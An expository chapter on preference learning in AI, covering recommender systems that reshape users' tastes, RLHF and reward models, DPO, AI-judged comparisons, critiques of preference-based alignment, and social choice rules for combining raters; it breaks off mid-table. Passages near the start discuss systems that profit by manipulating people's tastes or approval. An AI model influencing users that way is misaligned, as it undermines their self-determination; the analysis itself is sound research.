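The film viewer's tastes stayed the same while she learned about them, but a recommender system, which selects what a user sees, may change the user's tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that this is likely, because psychologists have found that people's preferences and behaviour shape each other. If a system gets someone to watch more of something, they may come to like it more, and the system will then recommend more of it.

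Their paper is a call for research and does not measure the size of the effect. Clicks alone would be poor evidence of it, because a user who clicks on more gossip may have come to like gossip or may just be offered less of anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar error, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

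*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change in response to what the system does. It is then unclear which reward function should evaluate each step. Suppose a viewer gets 5 units of utility from a month of documentaries and 2 from a month of gossip clips. After one month of clips, her tastes change, and she would get 9 from clips and 1 from documentaries. The total for a year depends on whose tastes we use:

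| Tastes used | A year of documentaries | A year of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 60 | 24 |
| Her tastes in each month | 60 | 101 |
| Her tastes at the end | 60 | 108 |

A system will choose the clips whether it maximises her satisfaction month by month or her satisfaction at the end of the year. Both objectives reward making her easier to please. The paper's main warning is that existing alignment methods may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence on people. The sums also assume that a 9 means the same before and after the change, although utilities on separately fitted scales are not comparable.

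Judging a system by a person's original tastes removes its incentive to change them, but it also gives the system no credit for changes the person would welcome. Someone who does not yet like opera may be glad to learn to enjoy it, and a system that served only her original tastes would never suggest it.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test for manipulation. A system *overrides* a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves her reward function badly. An advertisement would pass if it informed her and fail if it tricked her into buying something she doesn't want. The test requires us to know her reward function already, which is what we were trying to infer. Another problem is that if she is irrational to begin with, a system can serve her reward function better by taking control of her behaviour and making her rational. Armstrong and Mindermann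 acknowledge that their definition leaves out mental integrity and self-determination.

Franklin and colleagues think that we should also consult people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Many philosophers and economists think that we should serve the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard itself depends on a meta-preference, since some people feel most themselves when they are emotional and spontaneous.

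They also describe *preference-change preferences*, which concern how a person comes to have her tastes. She may accept changes that come from learning or practice and reject changes that come from addiction or from influences she can't detect, even if both would leave her liking the same things. I think this is the most promising of the proposals, because a system could use these preferences to rule out a method of influence without first deciding which tastes are right. A system that aimed only for her later approval could meet its goal by manipulating her into approving.

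A platform could apply the idea by asking the viewer in advance which changes she would welcome and giving her answer priority over her later clicks. That would mean relying on stated preferences. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has largely moved away from users' ratings because past behaviour predicts behaviour better. This is a good reason for a company that wants to predict clicks, but the viewer who clicks on gossip most may also want to watch less of it.

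## Comparisons by raters as training data for language models

Most of the comparisons that help turn a text predictor into an assistant come from raters, whom developers pay to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Raters are choosing for someone else, unlike a viewer who clicks on a gossip clip. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that it produces more answers of the kind raters pick. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

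The method became well known through work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues focused on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily demonstrate or score it, such as a robot's backflip. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach new behaviours like the backflip.

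For each pair, a contractor could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. Pairs that she couldn't compare were left out of the training data, so the reward function ranked all the clips, including those the contractor couldn't rank against each other.

### What the rater judges

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same *prompt*, the text that a user sends. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Because these pairs come from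 one ranking, the preferences they record are always transitive, even if the rater's choices would have formed a cycle when judging each pair separately.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and using cool water with a mild detergent. Answer B is friendlier and better written but recommends bleach, which damages wool. The rater picks A. She has no jumper to clean, though it is natural to say that she prefers A. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to work out what the user wanted, skip prompts where this was very unclear, and follow written guidelines on matters such as truthfulness and harm. A rater who loves chatty prose is supposed to disregard that taste. Her choice is less like preferring to read one novel over another and more like judging that one is better.

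A rater's choice between two answers can reverse when the instructions change, even if the rater's tastes stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. A rater could therefore prefer an answer that complied with a dangerous request in the first stage, but prefer a different one during evaluation.

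Ouyang and colleagues describe their method as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the practice to the economists' theory of revealed preference. "Stated" seems the better word, because the rater picks an answer for someone else to use. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended.

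### The reward model

A *reward model* is a network that predicts which answer a rater would choose. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, modified to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, using r(x, A) and r(x, B) as the utilities.

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

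loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer),

and the algorithm tries to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the untrained reward model scores the careful answer about the jumper 0.4 and the bleach answer 0.9. It predicts that a rater will choose the careful answer with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. The rater does choose it, so the loss is −log 0.38, or about 0.97. The algorithm then raises the first score and lowers the second. If the scores reach 1.1 and 0.3, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

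Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters choose the careful answer, which again corresponds to a gap of about 1. The gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent and wavers, or 73 raters are certain that the careful answer is better and 27 are certain that it is worse. The formula treats disagreement between people as if it were a weak preference held by a single person, which becomes a serious problem when groups of raters differ systematically.

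Raters often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two raters agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, about as many as a second rater would have, and 70 per cent of those made by raters outside the training group.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a contractor answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right answer is. If a contractor carelessly picks an option that the reward model scores 6 points below the other, this assumption reduces the loss from about 6 to about 3, so the model changes less to accommodate the mistake.

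The scores only rank answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer about the jumper wouldn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only differences. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe therefore doesn't show that the poem is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own example answers had an average score of 0.

### Training the policy

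The language model now becomes the policy. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers, and β sets how much the drift costs.

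The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on answers from the starting model, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange answers that score highly but that no rater would choose. The penalty also helps keep the answers varied.

For a given reward, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

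where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the careful answer with probability 0.2 and the bleach answer with probability 0.8, and the careful answer scores 1 point more. If β is 0.5, the best policy gives the careful answer 65 per cent of the time. If β is 2, it does so only 29 per cent of the time, and if β is 0.1, almost always. The raters' choices are the same in all three cases, so how far the model follows them depends on a number that the developer picks.

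Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This is good evidence that the method captured more than the quirks of the raters who supplied its training data. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and the test again measured which answer a rater would pick.

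### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a gap that depends only on the policy and the starting model:

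gap = β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this gap into the loss used to train the reward model, −log[1/(1 + e^−gap)], and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss.

In the jumper example, with β at 0.5, the probability of the careful answer rose from 0.2 to 0.65 and that of the bleach answer fell from 0.8 to 0.35. These changes imply a reward difference of 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) − 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8), or about 0.59 + 0.41 = 1, which is the difference we started from. Anyone who has both models can therefore calculate the rewards from the changes in probability, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form.

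At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so every gap is 0 and every predicted probability is 0.5. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the current gap ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable.

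The name "direct preference optimization" (DPO) is slightly misleading, because DPO still assumes that a hidden reward generates the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, and it treats disagreement the same way RLHF does. The main practical difference is that RLHF scores new answers as the policy generates them, while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed collection of pairs. The two methods have the same ideal solution but can produce different policies when data is limited. In both, a preference is a recorded choice between two answers, and whether training on such choices gives the model preferences of its own is a separate question.

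### When another model makes the comparisons

A language model can also replace the person who picks between answers. A developer writes a *rubric*, for example "choose the answer that is less likely to cause harm", and asks the model to apply it to each pair. The loss is unchanged because the formulas don't depend on who or what made the choice.

The holder of the preference does change, and is harder to identify. The judging model makes the choice, but the developer wrote the standard, and the model may have learned how to interpret words like "harm" from an earlier set of human raters. Disagreement also means something different. If the model judges the jumper answers 100 times and picks the careful one 73 times, the other 27 choices reflect randomness in one system rather than the views of 27 people who disagree.

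Smart and colleagues call the trend "alignment without humans". The papers they reviewed give several reasons for it, including that human raters are slow, expensive and unreliable judges of their own preferences. They worry that the trend leaves people with fewer ways to contest the values in a model. That worry is strongest where nobody outside the company sees the rubric, but a published rubric could be easier to dispute than the unexplained choices of 40 contractors.

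Current practice mixes these methods. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for correct answers without using comparisons. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* contrasts asking who the president is with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where someone has to judge which of two poems is better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a further shift towards stating values in ordinary language. Anthropic's *constitution* and OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, describe in prose how a model should behave. A rater who chooses between responses under such a document is even more plainly applying someone else's standard.

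### Outcomes or decisions

A rater who compares two stretches of behaviour could be judging what happened or how well the agent acted. Christiano and colleagues assumed the former. In their model, the probability that a rater picks a clip depends on its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters respond to *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable effects,

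regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)],

where V is the return that an ideal agent could expect from that point on.

One example compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 50 for a crash, and that the first car was safe at the start but can no longer avoid the crash by the end of the clip.

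| Clip | V(start) | Rewards during clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Swerving and scraping | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

On partial return the first clip wins, because nothing bad has happened yet. On regret the second wins, as most people would surely agree.

The two models also differ in what an observer can learn from a rater's choices. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A rater who judges outcomes and makes no mistakes will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so her choices don't reveal what the robot should do. A rater who judges decisions ranks the gamble itself, even when it turns out badly. The first rater gives an ordinal ranking of outcomes,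 while the second ranks lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited data from regret-based choices always identifies the best policies, while data based on partial return sometimes doesn't.

Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from online workers who watched a simulated delivery vehicle. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. However, the task used a simple grid where anyone can see which route is best. As Knox and colleagues point out, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

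When a language model writes one answer and stops, the two models of preference make the same predictions, because both answers begin from the same prompt and nothing follows them. Their predictions can differ in a longer conversation. If a user asks how to get wine out of a jumper but doesn't say what it is made of, one answer might guess the material and another might ask. Asking doesn't remove the stain, so a rater who prefers the question is judging how it sets up the rest of the conversation.

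*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a developer fits a model to such choices as if they measured reward. The number the model learns for each action is then its *advantage*, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. Advantage already accounts for future reward, so the agent could choose the action with the highest number at each step without summing over time.

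### Assumptions from three fields

Lambert's chapter, which draws on *Entangled Preferences*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Gilbert and Zick, explains how RLHF came to combine ideas from several fields. Economics and philosophy supplied the concept of utility, and with it the justification for representing preferences as numbers. Control engineering and reinforcement learning supplied the algorithms, and deep learning supplied networks large enough to work with ordinary text.

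Each field brought assumptions that suited its original problems. Control engineers worked on systems with a definite optimum, such as the least energy needed to complete a movement, and their cost functions always returned the same number for the same situation. Lambert argues that raters are less consistent. Their preferences can drift while they label a long series of examples, although training treats every label as independent. The way a screen displays the options can also affect which one they pick.

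Some of these differences are hard to see because the same words have different meanings. In reinforcement learning, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral principle, and papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them. Lambert also observes that most work on RLHF aims to improve a model's performance on particular skills and doesn't measure whether the model matches anyone's values. A muddled history is therefore a weak objection to using RLHF to improve those skills, but it matters more when developers claim that the method aligns a model with human values.

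### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the fullest case against such claims. They attribute four theses to what they call the *preferentist* approach:

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and assess AI systems by that standard.
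- A system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against a cluster of four views about preferences, and says that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Its objection to two of these views bears most directly on rater data. One is that human behavior can be modeled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and the other is that an AI system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The paper objects that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the basic facts about what people care about.

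Preference is a *thin* concept, because it records only that one option is better than another. "Helpful", "honest" and "beautiful" are *thick* concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The rater who rejected the bleach answer may have done so because bleach ruins wool, the answer was too long, or its friendliness seemed false. All three reasons produce the same label, but they would lead to different choices if the next prompt were about a white cotton shirt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system needs to know the reasons behind a preference to extend it to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

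Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that people can always weigh their values against one another. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A reward function has to score one option higher or score both the same, even if she can neither rank them nor consider them equal. They suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked.

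Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can work in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They think it is unsuitable for a general assistant that works with someone over a long period, because that person's preferences will change and depend on context. In their view, such a system should instead meet the *normative standards* of its role, which are those a good assistant ought to meet. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it informs the person without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind the person's requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards.

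This proposal is already partly reflected in existing practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that raters already make *goodness-of-a-kind* judgements, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, and that RLHF therefore trains models to meet the norms of a role. Here they object mainly to how researchers describe the method. Their proposal would still change what developers ask. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but also that a model ought not to do so. A developer who treats both answers as "preferences" could easily train on the wrong one.

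Smart and colleagues tried to find out how common this confusion is. They began with four influential papers, including those by Christiano and Ouyang, and selected 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Among papers that used human raters, 77 per cent didn't give the number of raters.

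The sample probably exaggerates the dominance of preferences, because papers that cite the founding work on RLHF are likely to use RLHF. The finding about preferences is still one of the review's more reliable ones, because Smart and colleagues agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. Some of the other findings are less reliable. Smart and colleagues agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed. They give their overall agreement as about 85 per cent, but the figures they list for 15 questions average only 70 per cent.

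### Preferences as evidence

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers increasingly doubt that aligning a machine with preferences is enough to align it with values. A defender of RLHF can agree and still collect comparisons, because one can treat a choice as evidence of what matters without believing that choices are what matters. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly distinguish their raters' preferences from any broader notion of human values. Comparisons are also practical because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, it is often easier to get people to judge which of two answers is better than to get experts to write good ones.

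Defenders of comparison data can also answer the objection that a rater's click contains no reasons. A reward model receives the full text of both answers and learns from thousands of pairs. If raters reject answers that recommend bleach for wool but accept them for white cotton, the length of the answers alone can't explain their choices. A network that already encodes information about fabrics can learn that the choices depend on the fabric. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. They also say that a machine can learn an approximation of a standard from comparisons, which is nearly the defenders' position.

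The remaining disagreement is about new situations. Comparisons can separate two explanations of raters' choices only if the explanations predict different choices for some pairs in the data, and a developer can't collect such pairs for situations nobody has foreseen. InstructGPT's success with new raters doesn't settle this, because those raters judged similar prompts by similar standards. A defender of comparisons can reasonably reply that a written principle also needs interpreting in unforeseen cases.

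Economists and philosophers have tried to filter out bad preferences. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others correct for bias or consult meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that every filter relies on a judgement from outside the preference framework, such as which conditions to exclude or what counts as being fully informed. They make a similar point about collecting data. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that it helps to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, which requires already understanding what integrity is.

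Edelman and colleagues don't think prose documents solve the problem. A rule against slurs, for example, can lead an automatic moderator to ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a word. They want *thick models of value*, which would represent explicitly what a value is, how it supports other values, and when a change in it is one the person would endorse. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. In the meantime, developers who accept the criticism can put thick concepts into the guidelines and rubrics, and use comparisons to teach a model how to apply them.

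## Combining the preferences of many people

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine their conflicting judgments. Social choice theory, which grew out of the study of elections and committees, examines how to do this well. It starts with each person's preference relation and looks for a rule that turns these relations into a single ranking or winner for the group. Researchers then speak of the group's preference as well as its members' preferences.

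### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three friends are choosing between a concert, a film and an evening at home.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Concert | Film | Home |
| Ben | Film | Home | Concert |
| Cleo | Home | Concert | Film |

Ann and Cleo prefer the concert to the film, Ann and Ben prefer the film to staying in, and Ben and Cleo prefer staying in to the concert. Each friend's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences are circular, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever option the friends choose, two of them would have preferred the same alternative.

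Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise his conditions, which in plain words are:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
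- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that the group ranks A above B whenever one particular person does. Majority voting fails because its results may not be transitive. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, a rule should relax the independence condition.

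That leaves many rules, and they can disagree. In an example from the same paper, 23 people vote on three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option wins under one of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs rule breaks by dropping the narrowest majority, A's win over B, leaving B first, C second and A third.

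### The voting rule inside reward learning

Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons is also a way of counting votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it follows the Borda count when raters' choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers by how often each one beats the others on average, which is the order of their Borda counts.

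*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, gives a short proof that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives higher scores to answers that win more often. The loss is lowest when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job to write a novel. Answer A urges her to do it, answer B sets out the costs and benefits, and answer C makes the same points as B less clearly. Fifty-five per cent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but A's average win rate is only 55 per cent. B beats A 45 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 72.5 per cent. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for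 A and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 63 per cent of raters will choose B over A, but only 45 per cent do. Ranking B above A is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice and 45 per cent of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable answers. Its critics complain that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

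The influence of answer C is harder to defend. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have come first. Adding C changed the order of A and B even though nobody changed their mind about either, which violates Arrow's independence condition. B and C are also *clones* in voting theory, because every rater who prefers one of them to A also prefers the other to A. Language models easily produce clones by making the same point in different words, and the number of versions in the data can then affect the scores.

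Ariel Procaccia and his coauthors have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near neighbours. Their guarantee assumes that win rates change smoothly as answers change, so raters must be almost evenly split between near-copies. The guarantee wouldn't cover this example, where every rater prefers B to C.

Cleaning the data can also change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In this example, the data would then record only A over B, A over C and B over C, and A would come first. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, though the developer may think of it as removing noise.

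Whether this matters depends on why raters disagree. If they are all judging a factual question, such as whether bleach ruins wool, most of the disagreement is error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores then rank answers correctly by average utility, provided the errors are independent and similarly distributed for every answer.

When raters want different things, a ranking learned from their comparisons can be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few users badly need to know about it. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, yet it loses most comparisons because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. They prove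 that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

One proposed method predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. In the data used to test it, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13 per cent in the best version of the method, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

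### Unanimity and majorities

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether reward learning meets two standard conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it does so.

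The scores for the novel question already violate the majority condition, since the ranking A, B, C agrees with a majority on every pair. They can't violate the unanimity condition as long as the model can give each answer any score. But a real reward model calculates its scores from features of the text and uses the same parameters for every answer. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss or many other loss functions can violate both conditions.

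A simplified version of their construction uses four answers and two features, both measured relative to answer Y.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60 per cent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, so they rank the answers W, X, Z, Y. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank the answers Z, Y, X, W. Every rater prefers Z to Y. But the best single pair of weights is about 0.19 for detail and 0.13 for warmth, which puts Z slightly below Y. Y and Z are so similar that their comparison has little effect on the weights, which mostly depend on the other five pairs of answers.

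The result is surprising because every standard voting rule respects a unanimous vote, but the mistake would do little harm if the two answers were nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues report that later work has found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

Ge and colleagues also design a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer that wins the most majority contests among those the model can place there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, which a developer with only a few comparisons from each rater would have to estimate. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear programming method that meets both conditions and ranks first any option that beats every other by majority. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment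 under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same two conditions.

### How much average utility can be lost

Another way to judge a rule is by how well off it leaves people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities multiplied by β. As in the Boltzmann model, a higher β means more reliable choices.

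Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. About 20 per cent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80 per cent give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The special answer's average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08, but every answer wins half its comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish the special answer from the rest. The 20 per cent have preferences ten times as strong as the other users', but this only means they choose the answer they prefer 99 per cent of the time instead of 62 per cent.

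Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large. RLHF without a drift penalty does worse, with a worst-case distortion between about β and about β²/4 for large β. The same bounds apply to public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes.

The drift penalty can make the loss much larger. Suppose 97 per cent of users give answer P a utility of 1, Q 0.2 and R 0, and the other 3 per cent want only R. P is the best answer, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the penalty effectively limits the choice to Q and R. Q has an average utility of 0.19 and R only 0.03. However, if P appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as either of the others, the scores of Q and R depend mainly on how often users choose them over P. With β at 5, users choose R over P 3.6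 per cent of the time and Q over P 3.2 per cent of the time. R has the higher rate because its few supporters nearly always choose it, and RLHF therefore favours R over Q.

In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with β. But the example requires raters to repeatedly compare an answer that the starting model rarely writes. Developers often collect comparisons between the model's own answers, as in the InstructGPT project. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how large the loss can be when the comparisons match the starting model's output. Their bounds describe worst cases and don't measure how much utility current models lose.

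### Lotteries and Nash learning

A reward function gives each answer a score, which puts all the answers in one order, so it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no such cycles, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair of answers.

They also show that, as the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain if raters' rankings are random in a particular way. Their model lets some answers be more popular than others, but real raters also share reasons for their rankings, and few would rank bleach first for cleaning a wool jumper. The result also counts cycles among the worst answers, which would hardly matter to users. It therefore doesn't show that cycles are common among the answers a developer would want a model to give.

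One way to handle a cycle is to choose an answer at random. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for this choice that no other set beats on average in a majority comparison. For the three friends, it gives each evening a probability of 1/3. For the 23 voters, it gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, 1/11. A loses to C by 7 votes and beats B by 1, so its losses and wins balance on average when B is seven times as likely as C.

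Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which applies this idea to language models. Developers train a network to predict which of two answers a rater would choose. They then train two policies against each other, each to produce the answer that the network predicts a rater would choose. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing its answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that the result has a distortion of at most about β/2, the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on drift.

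Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues show that, without a drift penalty, it mixes answers only if no single answer beats all the others by majority. For the novel question, Nash learning would always give A, which 45 per cent of raters rank last, while RLHF would always give B. We can't tell which answer has the higher average utility without knowing how strongly the two groups feel.

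Some of the research that Halpern and colleagues survey tries to find out how raters' preferences differ. Under suitable assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what types of rater there are and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Other projects train separate reward models for different groups or adapt a model to each user. This avoids combining everyone's preferences into one ranking, but a model that always adapts to its user may reinforce that user's existing views.

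### Elections and preference training

Results about elections don't transfer automatically to language models. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the main differences:

| | Election | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | A fixed set of people, who often rank every option | Evaluators who may not represent the population and who each compare a few pairs |
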